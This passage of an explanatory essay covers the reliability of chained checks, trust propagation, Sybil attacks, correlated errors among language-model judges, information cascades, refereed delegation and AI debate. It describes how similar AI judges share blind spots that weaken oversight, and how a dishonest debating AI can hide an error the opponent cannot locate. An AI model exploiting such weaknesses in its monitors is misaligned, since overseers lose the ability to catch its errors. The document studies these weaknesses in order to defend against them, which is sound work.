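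If every step has a check that catches 80% of its errors, and someone corrects those errors, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and all five steps succeed about 95% of the time. A single check at the end would work as well if it caught 80% of bad bridges, but the workshop would already have cut the steel, and the examiner would need to understand all five jobs.

The multiplication assumes that the steps fail independently. A simpler rule doesn't need that assumption:

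chance that at least one step fails ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here p₁ is the failure rate of the first step, p₂ that of the second, and so on. Adding the rates counts a bridge twice if two steps fail on it, so the sum can be too high but never too low. For five unchecked steps, the bound is 25%, compared with 22.6% if the failures are independent. For five checked steps, it is 5%. A town that will accept a 1% chance of failure overall can plan for a failure rate of 0.2% in each of five steps.

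The sum is exactly right when no two steps fail on the same bridge. If all five steps fail on the same difficult bridges, only 5% of bridges are bad. Shared errors therefore make a chain of work more reliable, but they make several checkers of the same claim less useful.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies the product rule to AI agents that delegate to one another. Three agents that are each right 85% of the time produce a correct contract review only about 61% of the time, though none of them reports a problem. In Mittal's simulation, a chain of five agents is right about 5% of the time when each is 55% reliable, and more than 80% of the time when each is about 92% reliable and a check catches half of each agent's errors. Better agents account for most of that gain, since five agents at 92% would be right 66% of the time without any checks. Mittal chose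 these reliabilities himself, so the simulation only illustrates the arithmetic.

Chains of recommendations lose reliability differently, because the checker at the end may still be good by luck even if one middleman is a poor judge. Suppose each middleman has an 80% chance of being a sound judge, a chain of sound judges always leads to a good checker, and any other chain leads to a random one, which is good half the time. With two middlemen, the checker is good with probability 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 82%. With five, the probability is 66%. As the chain grows, it falls towards the 50% that the builder would get by choosing at random. It can fall below 50% if a middleman is dishonest.

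### Who speaks for whom

Some decisions depend on authority rather than reliability. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, developed a logic for deciding whether a computer should grant a request that someone makes for themselves or on another's behalf. A *principal* is anything that can make a statement, such as a person, a machine or a cryptographic key. The logic builds on two expressions, "A says s" and "A speaks for B". Its main rules are:

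- If A says s, and A says that s implies t, then A says t.
- If A speaks for B, and A says s, then B says s.

A computer also has a list of who *controls* what. If A controls s and A says s, the computer treats s as true.

Suppose a town's payment system lists the chief engineer as controlling the statement "pay for bridge 12" and holds proof that a certain key speaks for her. A message signed with that key arrives, reading "pay for bridge 12". Because the key speaks for her, the system treats the statement as hers, and because she controls that statement, the system pays.

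Many systems add a *hand-off* rule, which lets a principal appoint others to speak for it. If the chief engineer says that her deputy speaks for her, he does. If he then says that a trainee speaks for him, the trainee's statements count as the deputy's and therefore as the chief engineer's. The trainee can release the money, although neither the town nor the chief engineer chose him. Christianson and Harbison object to this kind of transitivity.

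The logic takes signed statements and lists of permissions and returns a yes or a no. It cannot express that the deputy is right 90% of the time, and it gives the same answer whether or not the bridge is sound. In its basic form, "speaks for" covers everything a principal might say, so a deputy who should only approve payments could also approve designs. Abadi and colleagues let principals take on limited roles to reduce this risk.

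Later systems often require each delegation to be narrower than the one before, but their rules can leave gaps. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a system for AI agents in which every delegation lists the resources it covers and may not list any that its parent doesn't. But an empty list means "no restriction", so an agent limited to one database can pass on a delegation with an empty list, and the next agent can claim any database. Larsen and Moghaddam disclose this gap and recommend restricting every delegation.

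### Discounting and combining opinions

*Subjective logic*, developed by Audun Jøsang, handles degrees of trust. It splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r good results and s bad ones,

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

If the architect has seen a checker do 18 good jobs and no bad ones, her opinion is 0.9 belief and 0.1 uncertainty. She can turn this into one probability by adding half the uncertainty to the belief. This gives 0.95, the same as the beta estimate described earlier.

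*Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation* describes two operations on such opinions. One of them, *discounting*, weakens an opinion that arrives through someone else. In its usual form, the builder multiplies the architect's belief and disbelief by his own belief in her recommendations, and treats the rest as uncertainty. If eight of her past recommendations were good and none were bad, his belief in them is 0.8. Her belief in the checker is 0.9, so his is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, with 0.28 uncertainty. He should give the checker an 86% chance of doing a good job. The 18 good jobs the architect saw count for about as much as five that he had seen himself.

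*Fusion* combines opinions from separate sources by adding up the evidence behind them. If a second architect with an equally good record gives the same opinion based on 18 other jobs, the builder has evidence equivalent to about ten good jobs. His belief rises to 0.84 and the probability to 92%.

Both operations require honest counts of good and bad results, and a separate opinion about each recommender's referrals. Fusion also requires independent sources. If both architects had watched the same 18 jobs, fusion would count each job twice.

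A less obvious problem arises when two opinions reach the builder through the same person. Suppose the architect passes on two engineers' opinions of the checker, and she treats both engineers as fully reliable. Each opinion has a belief of 0.9, and the two are based on different jobs. If she fuses the opinions and the builder then discounts the result according to his trust in her, his belief is 0.76. If he discounts each opinion first and then fuses them, it is 0.84. The second figure is higher because that method treats his trust in the architect as two separate pieces of evidence.

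Researchers have proposed other rules. HandWiki's *Evidence-based Subjective Logic* (2022) describes a variant that discounts the underlying evidence instead of the belief, so it can handle networks of any shape. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, by Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, sets out requirements that discounting and fusion should meet and suggests operators that satisfy them. It is hard to say which rule is best because there is no agreed standard for how much a second-hand opinion should count.

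### EigenTrust

In a large network, most members have never dealt with one another. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published EigenTrust in 2003 to give every member of a file-sharing network a single score. It works as follows:

1. Each member subtracts its bad dealings with every other member from its good ones, and replaces any negative result with zero.
2. It divides these figures by their total, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1.
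3. The network's designers choose a few *pre-trusted* members, who share the whole score at the start.
4. In each round, every member passes its score on to others in proportion to its ratings of them, except for a fixed share, a, which goes back to the pre-trusted members. The rounds continue until the scores settle.

In symbols, member j's new score is

tⱼ = (1 − a) × (c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + … + cₙⱼtₙ) + a × pⱼ

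where cᵢⱼ is the rating that member i gives to j, tᵢ is i's current score, and pⱼ is j's share of the starting score.

Suppose *a* is 20% and Ann is the only pre-trusted member. She rates Ben and Cara equally, and they both rate only her. Dan and Eve are dishonest and rate only each other. Their scores are zero because nobody with a score rates them. But if Dan tricks Cara into giving him half of her rating, he gets a higher score than Ben.

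| Member | Nobody else rates Dan | Cara is tricked, a = 20% | Cara is tricked, a = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 56% | 38% | 62% |
| Ben | 22% | 15% | 15% |
| Cara | 22% | 15% | 15% |
| Dan | 0% | 17% | 5% |
| Eve | 0% | 14% | 3% |

Dan and Eve pass the score they receive from Cara back and forth, losing only a fifth of it each round. Raising a to 50% limits their gain, but it also makes everyone's score depend more on Ann's opinions, which harms the whole network if the designers chose Ann badly.

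EigenTrust also uses one number for both the quality of a member's files and the weight given to its ratings of other members. A member could supply excellent files for months and then use its influence to promote a friend who spreads viruses. The scores are also only relative, because they always add up to 1, so the best member of a terrible network can have the same score as the best member of an excellent one.

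### Paths that share a source

NostrAgent calculates a separate score for each relying agent. The agent's operator picks some trusted *roots*, and agents publish statements of confidence in one another, each with a weight between 0 and 1. Larsen and Moghaddam combine every path of up to four links from a root to the agent in question:

trust = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

The strength of a path, s, is the product of the weights along it, halved once for each link. A path of two links at full weight therefore has a strength of 0.25.

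This formula treats every path as independent evidence. Suppose two roots both have full confidence in the same reviewer, who has full confidence in a weather service. Each of the two paths to the service has a strength of 0.25, so the formula gives the service a score of 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375. But both paths depend on the reviewer's one opinion of the service. If that link counts only once, the reviewer's score from the two roots is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and the service's score is half of that, 0.375.

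Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge the problem and calculate that two such paths can overstate trust by at most 1/16, which is the difference here. But the error grows with the number of paths. If ten roots trusted the reviewer, the formula would give 0.94, while counting the shared link once would give 0.50. The ten roots' trust is good evidence that the reviewer is reliable, but only the reviewer has looked at the weather service. The case resembles Goldman's guru and his followers, except that here the followers endorse the guru, and the formula counts their endorsement as support for what he says.

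### Fake identities

A dishonest member that can invent other members can use them to create as many extra paths as it likes. John Douceur named this the *Sybil attack* in 2002, when he considered how a network with no central authority could tell whether two identities belong to different people.

A network can try to check that each identity belongs to a different person by giving each one a task that uses up computing power, but someone with ten times the minimum power can still pass as ten people. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same moment, even a single computer can take the tests one after another under different names. The network can also accept newcomers whom existing members vouch for, but a group of fake members can vouch for more fakes. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, it is always possible for one person to pose as many, except under unrealistic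 assumptions about how equal and how well coordinated the members are.

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation measure that gives members different scores can stop an attacker from matching the top score with fake members. A measure is *symmetric* if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the members are. The attacker can invent a copy of every member and have the copies rate one another as the originals do. The real and fake halves of the network then have the same pattern of ratings, so the copy of the most respected member scores as highly as the original.

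A measure can avoid the result by starting from particular members, as EigenTrust and NostrAgent both do, but this alone does not stop invented identities from raising a score. Suppose one of an agent's roots has full confidence in a dishonest reviewer, who endorses a bad weather service. NostrAgent's formula gives the service a score of 0.25. If the reviewer invents 20 identities, endorses them all and has each endorse the service, the score rises to about 0.95. Counting the root's confidence in the reviewer only once would keep the score below 0.5.

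Cheng and Friedman found that some measures of this kind resist fake identities. One uses only the strongest path, so the weather service stays at 0.25 however many fakes there are. The drawback is that two honest reviewers who tested the service independently also count for no more than one.

NostrAgent instead charges money for each identity. In Larsen and Moghaddam's tests, an identity cost 1,000 satoshis, or 0.00001 bitcoin. Five fake identities, which cost 5,000 satoshis in total, earned a trust score of 0.48, and 20 earned 0.998. Larsen and Moghaddam accept that the charge deters attackers but doesn't stop them. It might be enough to protect a service that sells weather forecasts for pennies, but it isn't a sufficient basis for choosing a bridge checker.

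When new identities are easy to create, it is also risky to trust strangers until they misbehave. Christianson points out that an attacker named Rob can come back as Bob, and nobody can tell that they are the same person. A licensing board that asks to see a passport makes both tricks much harder, but then everyone has to trust a central authority.

### Close groups and hubs

Alfano studies communities of about three to fifteen people as networks in which each link is one person's trust in another. In the closest groups, everyone trusts everyone else. At the other extreme is the *star*, in which everyone trusts one person at the centre, the hub, but has no connection with the others.

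News of a failure spreads more reliably in a close group than in a star. Suppose one of 15 builders discovers that a checker passed a dangerous design, and he tells everyone he knows. In a close group all the others hear it from him, but in a star only the hub does. If hubs pass on such news 70% of the time, nobody else finds out the other 30% of the time. If the hub is the checker herself, she has a strong reason to keep quiet. Alfano notes that financial fraud, academic fraud and sexual abuse often follow this pattern, with victims who don't know one another and so can't compare what happened to them.

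Alfano suggests that people who trust the same person have good reason to get to know one another, because doing so helps keep that person trustworthy. Much of this happens through gossip. He cites an estimate that people spend at least 60% of their conversation on relationships and personal experiences. He also cites computer research in which a message reached almost everyone in suitably shaped networks, even though each member passed it on only 60–80% of the time. Members of such a group can even learn from silence, because they would probably have heard if a checker had failed badly.

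Groups in which everyone knows everyone else are hard to enlarge. Fifteen people need 105 relationships, and 150 people need 11,175. If everyone is connected only through one central member, the same groups need 14 and 149. A large profession therefore usually needs hubs such as licensing boards.

Hubs can be better than close groups at correcting a mistaken reputation. If a board wrongly lists a checker as incompetent, she knows where to appeal, and one correction reaches everyone who consults the list. But if the board rejects her appeal, the builders who have had good results with her may not know about each other. In a close group, any builder who has had good results with her can speak up, and the rest can weigh his experience against the rumour.

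Rumours travel quickly in a close group and can look better supported than they are. A builder may hear from ten people that a checker is careless when nine of them heard it from the tenth. He can avoid counting one complaint ten times by asking each person whether they saw the bad work themselves.

A checker from outside the group is worse off, because she may have nobody in it to speak for her. Alfano warns that the shared identity and loyalty that hold such groups together also make members favour one another and distrust outsiders. He thinks groups can reduce this tendency but not get rid of it. A builder in a close group should therefore be wary of the group's low opinion of an outsider, particularly if no member has hired her.

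## What several checkers add when their errors overlap

The ten complaints a builder hears about a checker may all come from one witness. Similarly, a second checker adds little if she misses the same errors as the first, even if both read every page of a calculation.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose each checker misses 10% of wrong calculations. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. Otherwise the figure depends on the *correlation* between their misses, ρ, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two checkers miss exactly the same errors. When each misses a share m,

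share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m at 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 raises the share from 1% to 5.5%. The second checker then catches 45% of the errors that got past the first, instead of 90%. Under the threshold rule, the most the builder should pay for her check also falls by half.

The builder can't tell from either checker's own record that their errors overlap, because each still has a detection rate of 90%. He has to give both of them the same planted errors and see which ones each misses. Out of 100 planted errors, he should expect both to miss about one if their misses are independent, and five or six if the correlation is 0.5.

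Two checkers may miss the same errors because they learned the same wrong formula at the same college, took figures from the same faulty table, or because the second saw the first one's verdict before she started. Some errors are also hard for anyone to spot. If both checkers miss 55% of the hardest tenth of errors and 5% of the rest, each misses 10% overall, and their misses have a correlation of 0.25 even if they have nothing else in common. Hiring someone from another college wouldn't help with those hard errors, but giving the checkers more time might.

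### How similar language models' mistakes are

Language models can make the same mistakes because developers often train them on similar text in similar ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' errors overlapped in three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and on Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042. In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well the CV matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

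For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Helm, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

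This measure shows whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but not how often they are wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that covers both. It starts from

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5, the same as the correlation between the two checkers above. The full measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives each option.

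Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions made only a slight difference, so they don't seem to explain the trend.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small models with freely available weights were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.20. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites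 a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters.

Studies disagree about how much it helps to choose models from different families. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about images, found a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between models from one company and models from several. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear family effect in models' numerical estimates. It adds that mistakes in the answer key can produce overlap, because good models will all be marked wrong on the same questions. A relying agent should therefore measure the overlap on cases like its own, with answers it has verified, rather than infer it from which companies made the models.

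### When a model checks a similar model

A model can check another model's answer by working out its own and passing the answer if the two match. Suppose the checker also gets half of the questions wrong that the other model gets wrong. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, as on Helm, the checker passes 30% of the other model's wrong answers. It would pass 17% if each picked at random among three wrong options. The checker also rejects a correct answer whenever its own is wrong. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

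Judges that assess a written answer without an answer key also favour models like themselves. Goel and colleagues compared nine judges' ratings of 39 models. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Qwen model 41%. Each judge gave higher ratings to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. They note that this does not prove similarity caused the higher ratings, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

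Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine kinds of task. They calculated the gain from a check as the author's original error rate minus the residual error if the author keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. Models gained least from checking their own work, more from a check by another model in the same family, and most from a check by a model in a different family. The more closely the checker's own solutions resembled the author's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Checks also helped more in mathematics and logic puzzles than in factual recall, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the author.

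A second model may help because it differs from the first or because it is a better reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews, and excluded one batch because its origin was in doubt.

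The most independent checker is not always the best choice. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, six leading models were wrong 11% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.44. The small models were wrong 34% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Suppose a person reviews a leading model's choice whenever a second model disagrees with it. On these averages, using a second leading model would expose about half of the first one's errors, and the person would review 11% of all cases. Using a small model would expose 57% of the errors, but the person would review 35% of cases. The small model is better if catching more errors matters more than the extra review time.

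### How many votes a panel is worth

With more than two checkers, a formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much independent evidence they provide. If n checkers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their verdicts is about as precise as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent verdicts. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with a correlation of 0.5 is never worth more than two independent checkers.

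*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Its majority was right on 72% of items, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%), compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

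A panel with more effective votes can be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues' three leading models had only 1.4 effective votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of 11 strong and weak models had 3.8 effective votes and was right 91.5% of the time.

The correlation between pairs of checkers doesn't show how often all the checkers miss the same error. Suppose three checkers each miss half of all errors, any two of them have a correlation of zero, and errors come in four equally common kinds. All three might miss one kind, while only one checker misses each of the other three kinds, a different one each time. Then 25% of errors get past all three. Or all three might catch one kind, while only one checker catches each of the other three kinds, again a different one each time. Then no error gets past all three, although each checker's miss rate and each pair's correlation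 are the same as before.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and measures how often all the models in a large group fail on the same problem. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. No method of choosing among their answers could therefore score above 94.8% on the full set. Because there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

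### Information cascades

Checkers with different training and sources can still add nothing if they see one another's verdicts. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose half of all designs are sound, each checker's own examination gives the right answer 90% of the time, and passing an unsound design is as bad as rejecting a sound one. The checkers work in turn, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the findings behind them.

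1. The first checker follows her own finding.
2. The second can tell from the first verdict what the first checker found. If her own finding agrees, she gives the same verdict. If it conflicts, the two findings cancel out and she tosses a coin.
3. Suppose both have passed the design, but the third checker finds a fault. The first pass cancels out her finding, and the second still counts in the design's favour. There is a 63% chance that the design is sound, so she passes it too.
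4. The fourth checker knows that the third would have passed the design whatever she found. The third verdict tells her nothing, so she is in the same position and also passes it. So does everyone after her.

This is an *informational cascade*. The chance that the design is wrong is about 6% after two passes and still about 6% after a hundred. In general, if each examination points the right way with probability p, a long line of checkers settles on the wrong verdict with probability

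(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

This gives 25% when p is 70%. The first two checkers start a cascade whenever they agree, which happens 91% of the time when p is 90%.

Because so little evidence supports a cascade, a better-informed checker or a newly published fact can end it. Bikhchandani and colleagues also compare it with a case where each person sees the earlier findings as well as the verdicts. The fault the third checker found would then stay on record, and enough findings like hers would eventually change the verdict.

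*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments in which language models conformed to their peers' answers, but notes that a cascade also requires the agents' choices to feed back into what later agents see. A chain of reviewers has that feedback if each reads the last one's conclusion. Song describes an earlier pilot of his own in which reviewers who could see earlier conclusions merely confirmed them.

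### Private verdicts first

The builder can prevent a cascade by having each checker record her verdict before she sees anyone else's. If three checkers do this and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. With nine, it is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Each checker also has a reason to do the examination, whereas a checker in a cascade has little reason to, because she would sign regardless of what she found.

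If the checkers work separately, the builder has to pay for every examination in full, even if the first checker finds a fatal flaw. Three examinations at £8,000 each cost £24,000. He also can't ask the second checker to concentrate on a step that worried the first. Each verdict is less reliable on its own, because a checker who ignores the others is wrong 10% of the time, compared with 6% for one who follows a cascade. Working separately improves accuracy only when someone combines the verdicts. A reasonable compromise is for the checkers to seal their verdicts, then exchange findings and explain any change of mind.

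Keeping verdicts private does not prevent errors that come from shared training or a shared faulty table. If all three checkers learned the same wrong formula, they will reach the same wrong verdict even when they work separately.

### Voting and dispute

A majority vote fails when most checkers share an error, even if one of them has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results for 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

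The relying agent can use disagreements between checkers to decide where to look, instead of counting votes. It then needs only one checker who is right and a referee who can recognise the right answer once the checkers have narrowed down the dispute. A lawyer could settle many of the Colombian questions by reading the one article of the code that two models interpret differently.

### Refereed delegation of computation

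Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea for a client that wants a long computation done but cannot repeat it. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed *refereed delegation* in papers from 2011 and 2013. The client, who also acts as referee, uses two servers and assumes that at least one is honest:

1. The client sends both servers the same program and input. Each runs the program and records the state of the machine after every step.
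2. Each server commits to its record by sending hashes, short fingerprints of the data, so that it can't change the record later without being caught.
3. If the two final results match, the client accepts them.
4. If they differ, the referee compares the two records at the halfway point. If they match there, the first difference is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first half. The referee halves the remaining stretch again and again until it finds a single step where the servers agree on the state before and disagree on the state after.
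5. The referee carries out that one step and sees which server is wrong.

For a computation with a billion steps, the referee needs to make about 30 comparisons and run one step itself. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) describes a similar method in which the referee follows a tree of hashes down to the first block where the records differ. If a server's hashes don't fit together, that is enough to show that the server is dishonest. If the servers disagree about the first row of the record, which holds the input, the referee compares their versions with the input it sent.

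In refereed delegation, one honest server is enough because it can win a dispute with any number of dishonest ones. In a vote among three servers, two dishonest servers would win. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), refereed delegation is also simpler and much more efficient than methods that rely on a single untrusted server. However, at least two servers must do the whole computation.

The weak point is the third step, since the referee checks nothing if the servers agree. Two dishonest servers could arrange to give the same wrong result. *Outsourcing Computation* tries to prevent this by offering a large reward to a server that breaks the deal and reports the correct result. The reward doesn't help if both servers have the same faulty chip, because neither has the correct result to report. Refereed delegation therefore still needs servers whose errors don't overlap completely.

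### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems could debate a question in front of a judge who knows less than either. As in refereed delegation, each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the judge may only have to settle one small point. An engineer who couldn't check a 300-page bridge design might still be able to tell whether one bolt is strong enough.

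Much of the guarantee depends on conditions that a debate often lacks. Correct runs of the same program go through identical steps, so if two servers report different results, there is always a first step where they differ, but honest debaters may argue for the same answer in quite different ways. The referee can also carry out the disputed step exactly, while the judge of a debate may get the last point wrong or find the false side more persuasive. If the debaters are similar models that share a mistake, they may never disagree about it.

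A dishonest debater can also hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose it claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Its opponent can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. If the opponent has to attack one range, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the right one. The judge could run the quick test too, but most questions have no such test.

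Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses it by changing the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, still divides the question into smaller claims, but the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of choosing one to attack. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. These estimates allow for one false claim among the thousand, so the estimator hasn't accepted that the number is prime. The prover then has to show that one of the estimates is wrong, which it can't do because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

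The main theorem is that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. An argument with 1,000 independent parts that must all be true is not stable. If each part has a 99.99% chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 90% chance, but if each has a 99.9% chance, the conclusion has only about a 37% chance. An honest prover may therefore be unable to establish a true claim if its only argument is a long series of steps that must all be true. It would do better with several separate lines of evidence, so that the conclusion still holds if one is weak.

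## Who does the checking and who pays for it

Somebody has to pay the debaters, judges and extra checkers, and the bill grows if everyone who relies on a claim buys a separate check. Suppose a firm publishes a standard footbridge design and 50 towns want to build it. If each town pays an engineer £8,000 to check the same calculation, they spend £400,000 in total. One engineer could check it for all of them for £8,000. The towns would need a way to make sure she does the check and reports the result honestly, but even if that costs another £12,000, they save £380,000.

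In general, m agents who each check at cost K spend mK. A shared checker costs K + D, where D is the *delegation cost*, the cost of keeping her honest. Leaving the claim unchecked also has a cost, S, the average loss that a check would prevent. Sharing a checker is worthwhile when

K + D ≤ min(S, mK)

### Monitoring the monitor

The condition comes from the economics of banking. Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, explained banks as shared checkers that monitor borrowers on behalf of thousands of depositors. The depositors can't see whether the banker monitors the borrowers, so he may need checking too. Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, uses a simplified example to show how depositors can avoid having to watch the banker.

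A borrower needs $1 million, and 10,000 investors have $100 each. His project has an 80% chance of bringing in $1.4 million and a 20% chance of bringing in $1 million, but only he will see which. Monitoring him costs each investor $200, so if they all did it they would spend $2 million, twice the size of the loan.

Investors who don't monitor can't ask for a share of the profits, because the borrower could claim there were none. They can only demand a fixed repayment and shut the project down if he pays less. In the example, a shutdown destroys everything the project has earned. To make 5% on average, the investors have to demand $1,312,500, which he can pay only if the project does well. If it does badly, they shut it down and $1 million is lost, so the average loss is $200,000. A lender who knew the project had brought in only $1 million could accept that sum instead. Monitoring therefore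 saves $200,000 on average, which is S.

In Diamond's solution, the investors treat the banker as they would have treated the borrower. The banker promises them a fixed sum, and they close the bank if he pays less. This doesn't work for a bank with one loan, which would fail whenever its borrower did badly. But if the bank has two loans whose results are independent, the profit on a good one can cover the shortfall on a bad one, and the bank fails only when both go badly, which happens 4% of the time.

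The banker also has a reason to monitor the loans. If one of the two loans goes badly and he has monitored it, he can collect the $1 million, pay the depositors in full and keep a little for himself. If he hasn't, he can't tell a borrower who has only $1 million from one who is hiding another $400,000. He has to shut the project down, so the bank fails and he gets nothing. The depositors only need to notice whether he has paid them.

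Delegating monitoring to the bank has a cost because the bank sometimes fails and because the banker must earn enough profit to have a reason to monitor. These two costs are about $40,000 and $60,800 per loan, or $100,800 in total. Diamond gives $140,800, but he seems to charge the full $80,000 average loss from closing the bank to each of its two loans. Either figure is well below the $200,000 that monitoring saves, and the borrower pays 18.875% interest instead of 31.25%. With a very large number of independent loans, the delegation cost falls towards zero.

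A firm of bridge checkers could make a similar promise. Suppose it passes 1,000 designs and agrees to pay £2 million for each bridge that fails. If it is as good as the better checker in the earlier examples, about 12 bridges will fail, and it can cover the payments by charging each town about £23,000 extra. A firm that passed every design unread would have about 100 failures and go bankrupt. The same promise about a single bridge would be much weaker evidence of careful checking, because even a careful checker sometimes passes a bridge that fails.

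Diamond warns that borrowers tend to get into trouble at the same time, which makes a bank less safe than his example suggests. Similarly, if all 1,000 designs relied on the same faulty wind table, even a careful firm could go bankrupt. The promise also works better for bank deposits than for bridges because depositors know straight away if the bank hasn't paid. A town may not discover a flaw for decades, and by then the firm's owners may have spent the fees.

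### Free riding

If the 50 towns don't agree to share a checker, each would rather another town paid for the check. Suppose a check costs c, catches every error and protects all n towns. If nobody checks, each town loses L on average, the chance of an error times what the error would cost that town. Each town has to decide whether to pay without knowing what the others will do.

If c is less than L, the towns won't all skip the check, because any one of them would gain by buying it. They won't all buy it either, because any one of them could save the money. It would be stable for one town to check while the rest relied on it, but they have no obvious way to settle which town that should be. If they all behave alike, each checks with some probability x, and x must leave a town no better off checking than not checking. A town that checks pays c. A town that doesn't loses L if none of the other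 n − 1 towns check, so

c = (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ × L

The probability that a given town doesn't check is therefore (c/L)^(1/(n − 1)). Nobody checks if all n towns make that choice, which happens with probability

(1 − x)ⁿ = (c/L)^(n/(n − 1))

The table gives the results when a check costs a tenth of each town's expected loss. For example, the check might cost £8,000 if the design has a 4% chance of an error that would cost each town £2 million.

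| Towns | Chance that a given town checks | Average number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 50 | 4.6% | 2.3 | 9.5% |

A single town would always buy the check. As more towns depend on the design, the chance that nobody checks it rises, even though an error would cause a larger total loss. The towns also waste money, because they buy about two checks on average when one would be enough.

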